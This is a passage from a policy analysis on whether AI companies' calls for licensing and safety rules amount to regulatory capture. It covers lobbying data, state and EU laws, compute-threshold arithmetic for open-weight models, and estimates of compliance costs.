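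A second common reply, that the proposers would have to obey the same rules, is weaker than it sounds. Salop and Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Karpf adds that Anthropic wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted, so its extra cost would be small.

The reply is more convincing where Anthropic gives something up before anyone else has to. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. But the law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in a companion post, so the company has accepted a much shorter wait than it recommends for the industry. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that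 investors did not see the plan as a great sacrifice, though share prices move for many reasons.

Amodei has answered Erickson's complaint that the September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which would fall mainly on large companies. The November essay, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, opposes any weakening of liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. It also says that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. An incumbent looking for easy protection would probably want the opposite on both points. However, the October draft bill would have displaced some state laws, so the test will be which position Anthropic's lobbyists defend when Congress drafts a law.

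Supporters also say that people should judge a warning by its evidence, whoever gives it. That is right, but evidence of danger supports having some rule, and the capture charge is mostly about which rule. A person can believe everything about the Hugging Face attack and still suspect a clause that burdens one kind of competitor.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly, and they listed regulatory capture and the centralisation of AI development among the risks of their own proposal. This is some evidence of their good faith, especially as several of them worked for the companies concerned, but it does not make the proposal any safer from capture.

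Support from outside the industry is a better answer than any of these. People with no model to sell reach similar conclusions, so licensing cannot be just a scheme that incumbents invented. But in supporting federal standards, ARI does not endorse every condition Anthropic or OpenAI might attach to them.

### Anthropic's statement on open weights

In July 2026, Anthropic declined to sign the open letter in defence of open weights, and David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

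He also admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said that had never been his goal. The ban would bind legitimate American businesses, so it would be unlikely to stop criminals or terrorists. He proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

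Amodei thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones, but he wants to settle the question with tests. He mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio that might make open models safer. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would have to take part.

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick (2026) objected that Amodei opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* made a similar point more neutrally, describing the three measures as chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become.

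Masnick objects most sharply to action against distillation. He argues that if every capable model has to pass a safety test, the test will catch a dangerous one however its developer trained it, so acting against distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. He also rejects Scott Bessent's description of distillation as theft, since the frontier companies trained their own models on whatever information they could get.

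This is a good argument against distillation rules as a safety measure, but Amodei defends them mainly on other grounds. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States in military power, perhaps with a model that it never releases. American tests would not cover such a model, but rules against distillation might slow its development. The rules would also protect Anthropic's prices, whatever the intention, and Anthropic has never released an open-weight model that they might harm.

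Masnick accepts that safety testing is important and that some version of it may be legitimate, but he worries that a legal mandate will turn it into box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. How much it would cost is an empirical question. The standard for passing could harm open developers more than the cost of testing, because a regulator that relies on safeguards might pass a hosted model and fail an identical open one. Amodei says tests should settle whether open models are riskier, but officials would still have to choose how much extra risk is acceptable, and Anthropic would have a strong commercial interest in a strict choice.

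### Which models would face the tests

The July statement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own framework. The statement calls for testing all sufficiently capable models, but the framework covers a developer only if it passes a compute threshold *and* has large AI revenue or research spending. Amodei reconciles the two by describing industry proposals that exempt "less capable models, such as those from startups and academia". But he was writing during a dispute over Kimi K3, a start-up's model that came close to the American frontier.

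Three hypothetical developers, whose models are equally good at breaking into computer networks, show how much depends on the wording. The last two columns show whether ARI's August blueprint and the July statement, read literally, would also cover them.

| Developer | Training compute | Yearly finances | June framework | August blueprint | July statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that publishes weights | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $5 billion on AI research, including $400 million on training | Covered | Covered | Covered |
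| Well-funded start-up | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million in revenue; $400 million on research, including $150 million on training | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Small firm that distils a better model | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million in revenue; $20 million on research | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

ARI sets its thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of yearly spending on training, so its plan would cover well-funded start-ups that Anthropic's would exempt. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not set its thresholds to target young competitors.

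Neither plan would require tests of the small firm's model, though it is as dangerous as the others. Anthropic itself points out that distillation produces a far more capable model than training from scratch with the same computing power. If the exemption stays, the law could miss some of the dangerous models it was meant to cover. If Congress replaces it with a pure capability threshold, the small firm would have to pay for tests and wait for the results, and the companies would lose their best reply to the charge of capture.

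Under Anthropic's framework, a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a capability-based definition of a frontier model, though its spending test could remain. For now, both plans depend on the worst risks staying with a few rich companies. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, but it looks less safe after Kimi K3, and an exemption based on it may not last as long as the law.

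## The case that companies capture policy by weakening rules

Critics of licensing suspect AI companies of wanting rules strict enough to keep competitors out. Many people who study lobbying worry instead that companies will keep the rules weak or stop governments from making any. Either could be regulatory capture, but the remedies conflict because the first group wants to remove requirements from a bill and the second wants to stop companies from removing them.

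### What policy experts told interviewers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who watch lobbying closely, because most of it happens in private. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

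Wei asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were trying to influence it and what those companies wanted. He then showed them a table of ways to influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most at the time. Two authors drew up a list of codes for the answers. The other two applied the codes to the transcripts independently, and the first pair settled any disagreements. The authors describe agreement as very high but give no statistic.

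| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or controlling the computers it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones | 9 |
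| Status | Relying on officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns, or offering perks such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Setting the agenda takes a company little effort, because it doesn't have to defeat a bill that nobody proposes. Interviewees said lobbyists regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Companies also steered discussions toward technical details, where officials were at a disadvantage. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Even a voluntary safety policy can set the agenda if legislators treat it as the natural starting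 point for a law.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to need protection, which is no longer true. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. But the former staffer suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. This would raise rivals' costs, so more than three interviewees may have noticed that companies could use policy against competitors.

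Interviews like these can show what informed people believe, but not whether the lobbying worked. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting fifteen times and donations four times, but that does not mean agenda-setting is more powerful, and showing people a list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through referrals, not at random, and spoke to them before the main fights over state laws. Most interviewees did not think US policy had already been captured. The group named 14 different goals for regulation, so there is no agreed standard for calling a rule too weak.

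A larger study has similar limits. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments against regulation in those articles were that it stifles innovation and that it is red tape. But the two people who read each article at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The list is also very broad. It includes exaggerated claims about a product and disregard for existing law, neither of which necessarily changes a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

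### Safety as an argument for waiting

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to delay binding rules. They build on a 2003 article by the law professor Tim Wu, who distinguished two ways to reduce a law's burden: avoiding it, as file-sharing networks tried to avoid copyright, and changing it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also change the law. Their main example is evaluations, the tests companies run to check whether a model has dangerous abilities.

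The argument is that companies treat tests of their models as good enough for self-regulation but not for government regulation. In their voluntary safety policies, companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they present the tests as strong evidence. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the same companies describe the science of testing as immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei cited its immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when discussing California's Senate Bill 1047. The next step is always more research, which the companies help to fund.

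These two claims can both be true, because a rough test may help an engineer decide whether to look further and still be a poor basis for a fine. Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are useless or that companies are lying about them. If a company kept asking for delay after the tests had improved, that would be evidence that its objection was a pretext. Anthropic has at least partly passed this check, since it said in June 2026 that the evidence now justified binding rules. OpenAI has moved less far, to supporting compulsory tests that cannot stop a release.

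Companies also try to shift duties onto others. Several of Wei's interviewees said that developers wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, which would put the burden on the businesses that deploy a model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines this choice with a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The government can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard, while a suitable standard for both can improve safety and performance together.

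This is likely because the creator moves first and can leave safety work to a specialist who will have to do it anyway. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has shown that it describes a real AI law. Where it holds, a rule that lobbyists have weakened could count as what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, because the public would be better off with no rule.

### What companies did when a law was possible

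The first good evidence that companies' public and private positions differed comes from Europe. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI had wanted this, but so had many others who asked for the same thing, so the documents do not show that its lobbying caused the outcome.

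OpenAI wrote that paper eight months before the hearing, so it doesn't prove that Altman was insincere. The two positions are compatible, because Altman wanted licences only for future, more powerful models. But the company had argued against strict duties for the product it was selling.

Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test, because it would have made developers answerable for taking reasonable care. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) all opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, stresses that the bill was narrow and that much of the industry fought it hard. Anthropic instead asked the legislature in July 2024 to remove the state's power to penalise poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new regulator. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that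 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two years later, Anthropic proposed a federal agency that could act before harm occurred, roughly the power it had asked California to give up.

After the veto, Senator Wiener wrote a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, which became the state's transparency law. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing up to federal or European arrangements instead. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step. a16z complained that it regulated the development of AI and would entrench the largest companies.

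New York's RAISE Act shows the same weakening within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad and worried about the fines for smaller companies. The AI Alliance, a group Meta and IBM founded, campaigned against it. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum first fine to $1 million and brought the text close to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support.

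In Illinois, Anthropic backed Senate Bill 315, the third of the state transparency laws.

The companies are more clearly divided over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for companies including Google and Meta were pressing for the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

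| Company | Rules it has backed or accepted | Rules it has opposed or tried to loosen | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing agency, in 2023 testimony; RAISE Act after its revision; compulsory federal tests without a veto | EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models; SB 1047; sought other ways to comply with SB 53 | For, once Congress has copied the main state rules |
| Anthropic | SB 53; RAISE Act after its revision; Illinois SB 315; federal power to block releases | Early enforcement under SB 1047; first version of the RAISE Act, through its co-founder's criticism | Against the 2025 ban; its October 2026 draft bill would displace some state laws |
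| Google | Voluntary White House Accord | SB 1047 | For the 2025 ban |
| Meta | SB 53, once signed; voluntary White House Accord | SB 1047; RAISE Act, through the AI Alliance | For the 2025 ban |
| a16z | A national framework in place of state laws | SB 1047; SB 53; RAISE Act | For |

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act after it could no longer stop a release, and Meta became more favorable to California's rules only when they required nothing beyond disclosure. This fits the theory that companies weaken rules and then accept what is left. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that the early bills were badly drafted and the later ones were better. Academics and open-source developers also disliked SB 1047, and the governor had his own reasons for vetoing it.

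### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies in the United States must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table shows the figures for April to June 2026. The Google and Microsoft figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Amazon's from Quartz (2026), and the rest from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

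| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

Meta spent almost twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but the two model developers are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and OpenAI had its most expensive quarter yet. Six companies, including these two, Meta and Nvidia, together paid for 324 lobbyists, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

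Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The 23% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts some spending that the other reports leave out, so comparing its third-quarter total with the table would exaggerate the growth.

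These totals provide little evidence for or against either theory of capture, because they cover everything a company lobbies on and don't separate money spent for stricter laws from money spent against them. Anthropic's filings for the second quarter list AI safety standards, but also export controls, defence procurement and health care. The Commerce Department had forced it to shut down two models that quarter, which would have given any company a reason to lobby. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and privacy, and Meta's lobbyists spent part of their time on child safety online.

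Campaign money is easier to interpret, because the main groups have taken sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework and opposes most state regulation of AI. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta set up its own super PACs and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them, according to Issue One. Quartz put the AI industry's total commitments through super PACs at no less than $265 million by July 2026.

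Public First Action is the main group on the other side, and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, *New York Post*). The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Bores, Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost. Other legislators may well have noticed what could happen to someone who sponsors an AI safety law.

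Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also co-founded Public First, a campaign group that relies heavily on Anthropic's money. ARI supports federal safety standards and has no models to sell, but this connection makes it less independent than it might seem. Its proposals are still stricter than Anthropic's in several places.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it probably is, but Anthropic's $40 million is on the other side. A critic of licensing could reply that this exception supports the case against licensing, since the company paying for regulation is also the one most often accused of wanting protection from competitors. James Lewis, a former US diplomat quoted by Earle, makes this argument, saying that a company benefits from regulation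 that hinders its competitors.

The donations show that Anthropic wants some regulation badly enough to pay for it. But Public First supports safeguards in general, and electing its candidates would not secure any particular clause. A company that mainly wanted a barrier against open-weight competitors would have cheaper and more precise ways to get one, such as drafting the relevant clause.

### What companies put in writing to regulators

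Companies can also influence policy by giving officials so much technical material that they come to depend on it. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in the comments that federal agencies invite before they make rules or issue guidance. They found 40 requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. They removed duplicates, attachments and anything under two pages from the 13,698 submissions, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other kind of commenter.

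The researchers used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, after checking its work against comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant. Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation:

- Universities and civil society groups cited about 2.4 and 2.3 times as many sources as businesses.
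- Government bodies cited about 2.2 times as many.
- Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many, with more references to laws and government documents.
- Individuals cited about 38% fewer.

Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. About 64% of the businesses' self-cited research had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, though this result is exploratory.

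Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. This is consistent with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But they counted citations and did not examine what commenters asked for or whether they got it. A business comment with no footnotes might still influence an official more than a professor's comment with fifty, because the official expects the company to know its own product. The business category also covers every kind of company, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. And a company that can get a private meeting has less need to persuade anyone in a public comment.

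### The same test for companies that profit from open weights

An exemption can be as valuable to a company as a rule that keeps competitors out, because its competitors still have to pay for tests and audits. Companies that release open models, or invest in start-ups that use them, therefore stand to gain from exemptions for open weights, just as closed developers stand to gain from strict conditions on open weights.

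The clearest case is the French start-up Mistral, which built its reputation on open-weight models. Two of Wei's interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a co-founder and adviser of the company. He then lobbied for changes to the EU AI Act that would have spared Mistral from some requirements. Critics of licensing would have called this capture if a former American official had done it for OpenAI. Another interviewee complained that companies had tried to stretch the Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute threshold.

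Larger companies have made similar requests. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and that the AI Alliance wanted exceptions for open models throughout SB 1047. They also point out that companies benefit from vague definitions. Meta calls its Llama models open source although they don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and a loosely worded exemption would cover them anyway.

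*The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an older commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that much of the opposition to regulation reflects commercial interests. It counts 30 lobbyists working for Meta and notes that a16z's campaign against regulation suited the firm's large portfolio of AI companies. However, universities and volunteers make much the same case for open models, though they have far less to gain.

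Meta's changing business may show whether it supports exemptions for open models on principle or for commercial reasons. If it keeps its best models closed and still defends the exemptions, it probably believes in them. If its lobbyists lose interest in the exemptions or start asking for conditions on open release, its earlier position was mostly commercial.

### Different companies, different aims

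Companies are on record loosening particular bills far more often than seeking a licensing law. OpenAI did not visibly campaign for such a law after Altman's request in 2023, and two years later he was asking for a light touch. Google, Meta and a16z have mostly resisted binding rules. Anthropic is the exception, because it has funded candidates who support regulation and has asked for a government power to block releases. But its October draft bill set such strict conditions for using that power that some supporters of regulation saw the draft as an attempt to weaken the law.

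The leading AI companies disagree about so much that the simplest version of the capture charge, in which they jointly seek a licence to keep everyone else out, is hard to believe. An individual company might still want one for that reason. The evidence is also biased, because few of the bills the companies have fought over would have created a licence, so a company that wanted one had little to endorse. The MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, now gives companies such a bill to endorse.

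Both kinds of capture can happen in the same law. Suppose a bill requires developers to keep dangerous models off the market and to file a long report every six months. Lobbyists persuade legislators to drop the ban on dangerous models but keep the reports. The large companies already write such reports, so the law costs them little, while a smaller competitor has to hire people to produce them. The law then creates paperwork without protecting the public, the outcome Marcus warned the Senate about in 2023. Someone who checked only whether the companies had made the law stricter or weaker would miss this.

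### What disclosure would settle

Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on, the agencies it contacted and its total lobbying spending for the quarter. Companies don't have to disclose whether they supported a bill, what changes they wanted, how much they spent on each issue or which officials they met. Requiring them to state their position on each bill would be a simple improvement that would at least show whether they lobbied for or against it.

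The wording that companies propose would be even more useful. OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act became public because European law gives people a right to official documents, and Anthropic's draft bill became public because Politico obtained a copy. If legislators had to publish any draft or amendment a company sent them, outsiders could compare it with the final text. They could also see whether a company kept deleting limits on what it could release, which would weaken the law, or kept adding duties that it already met and its competitors would struggle to meet, which would turn the law against those competitors.

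Companies can also act through trade associations and nonprofit campaign groups, so the same rule would have to cover the associations, and the campaign groups would have to name their donors. Most evidence of intent would be in the companies' internal documents, which they are unlikely to hand over without a subpoena.

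## Who would pay for a licensing regime

A company can use a rule against its competitors only if the rule applies to them. Whether licensing would hurt small and open-weight developers most therefore depends on which developers legislators exempt and how much compliance costs the rest.

### Three ways to draw the line

Legislators can set the licensing threshold by training compute, company size or model capability. Training compute is known early, but it has become a poorer guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of this kind do better when they use more compute on each answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

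A compute threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will cross it as chips get cheaper. Training compute is also hard to count. Many developers train on text that another model wrote, and training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to generate that text, or lost in a crash, should count towards the total. If the law is unclear, a developer near the threshold has good reason to choose the interpretation that keeps it below.

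They would rather cover companies by their yearly spending on AI research or computing. Accountants can check this spending, and almost no university or volunteer project would spend enough to be covered. But financial tests can miss developers that distill models cheaply and well-funded start-ups with few sales, as the earlier comparison of three developers showed. Revenue may also come from business unrelated to AI. The state laws described below count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a lab of twenty people could count as large because a supermarket chain owned it.

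A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and experts disagree about how to measure the most worrying abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative standard, which covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This standard keeps up with the field without new legislation. It could also be the hardest on small open developers, because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones and coverage doesn't depend on how much money a developer has.

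### Which side of the line a model falls on

The rule of thumb given earlier, six operations per weight per token, is the sum of two steps. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of California's 10²⁶.

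California's revenue test doesn't affect this model, because the compute test exempts it however rich its developer is. With three times as many weights, the model would take 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the developer's duties would depend on its revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have a few basic duties, while a company with $600 million would have all the duties in the law. Anthropic's June framework has a lower compute threshold, so it would cover the richer company with either model, but it would normally exempt the start-up.

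The calculation changes for a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights are divided into groups called experts. A small component sends each token to only a few experts, so the estimate counts only the weights used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every weight would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

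A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to its legal status. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every weight were active, which is above both thresholds. It would take only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, if 50 billion weights were active.

### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has two main tiers for general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the think tank CSIS, puts the thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers in the lower tier must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

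Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, let anyone use, modify and share the model, and not make money from it. Under the Commission's guidance, making money can include charging for technical support, training or maintenance, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A company that gives its model away and sells support may therefore lose the exemption, depending on how closely it ties the two. Meta's Llama probably fails to qualify because its terms make very large companies negotiate separately.

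The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk", or smaller models that the Commission designates as posing it. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* adds that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training ends.

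*Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) finds that the Act's exemptions for open source are very limited. It also argues that the Act's loose definitions encourage "openish" systems, whose makers benefit from the open-source label without being fully open.

The Commission has been more lenient toward people who modify models. Under its 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model with 400 billion weights, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold, so almost nobody who adapts an open model will exceed it by accident.

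### Where the state laws draw it

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifiers, such as New York's exemption for academic research at accredited universities. Illinois kept both thresholds in its final law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only California's law was in force in late 2026; the other two take effect in January 2027.

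Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Legislators dropped that test, which would have been a serious problem for small open developers because they often rely on distillation as a cheap method, although the main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models.

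The next table applies the rule of thumb to open-weight models whose developers have published the necessary figures.

| Model | Developer | Weights active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
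| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, a nonprofit | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

Meta and Nvidia are the two developers above the EU's threshold, and both can easily afford lawyers. They have until August 2027 to bring models this old into compliance. The other developers fall in the lower tier unless the Commission designates them, and none of the six models reaches the states' threshold. But all six date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers' newer models may well be larger.

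Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies knows exactly which of them have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked only three such models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. In *Big tech, meet big oversight*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law to affect Anthropic and Google as well. The firm is probably right, because a count of known models is bound to miss some.

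The state laws also tie most of their duties to frontier models, even when they single out large developers. OpenAI is a large developer with at least one model above the compute threshold, but its open-weight gpt-oss-120b almost certainly took far less compute, so OpenAI would not need to publish a transparency report for it. For now, a company of any size can release a fairly capable open model without meeting the states' main requirements.

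### Estimates of what compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) contains the most detailed published estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The AI policy nonprofit priced the duties in the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal tests, and it added a third to that time for each tenfold increase in compute. It based the cost of outside tests on interviews and comparable industries, and took the cost of documentation and quality management from a Commission study.

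| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | about €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | 0.07% |

Both sides can use these figures. The smallest developer pays 19 times the share that the biggest one does, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. But 1.34% is not much, and The Future Society concluded that even stricter rules would not hold back innovation.

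That conclusion depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society assumed that every developer buys its own chips and pays its staff €41 million a year, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. If the payroll were €5 million and everything else stayed the same, compliance at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about 3.3% of investment. A volunteer project training on a donated supercomputer might not have €800,000 in cash for compliance.

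The estimate also suggests that the final Act's open-source exemption saves developers very little money. The exemption covers documentation, which accounts for only €20,000 to €30,000 of the €360,000 in the fourth column. The rest is for a quality management system.

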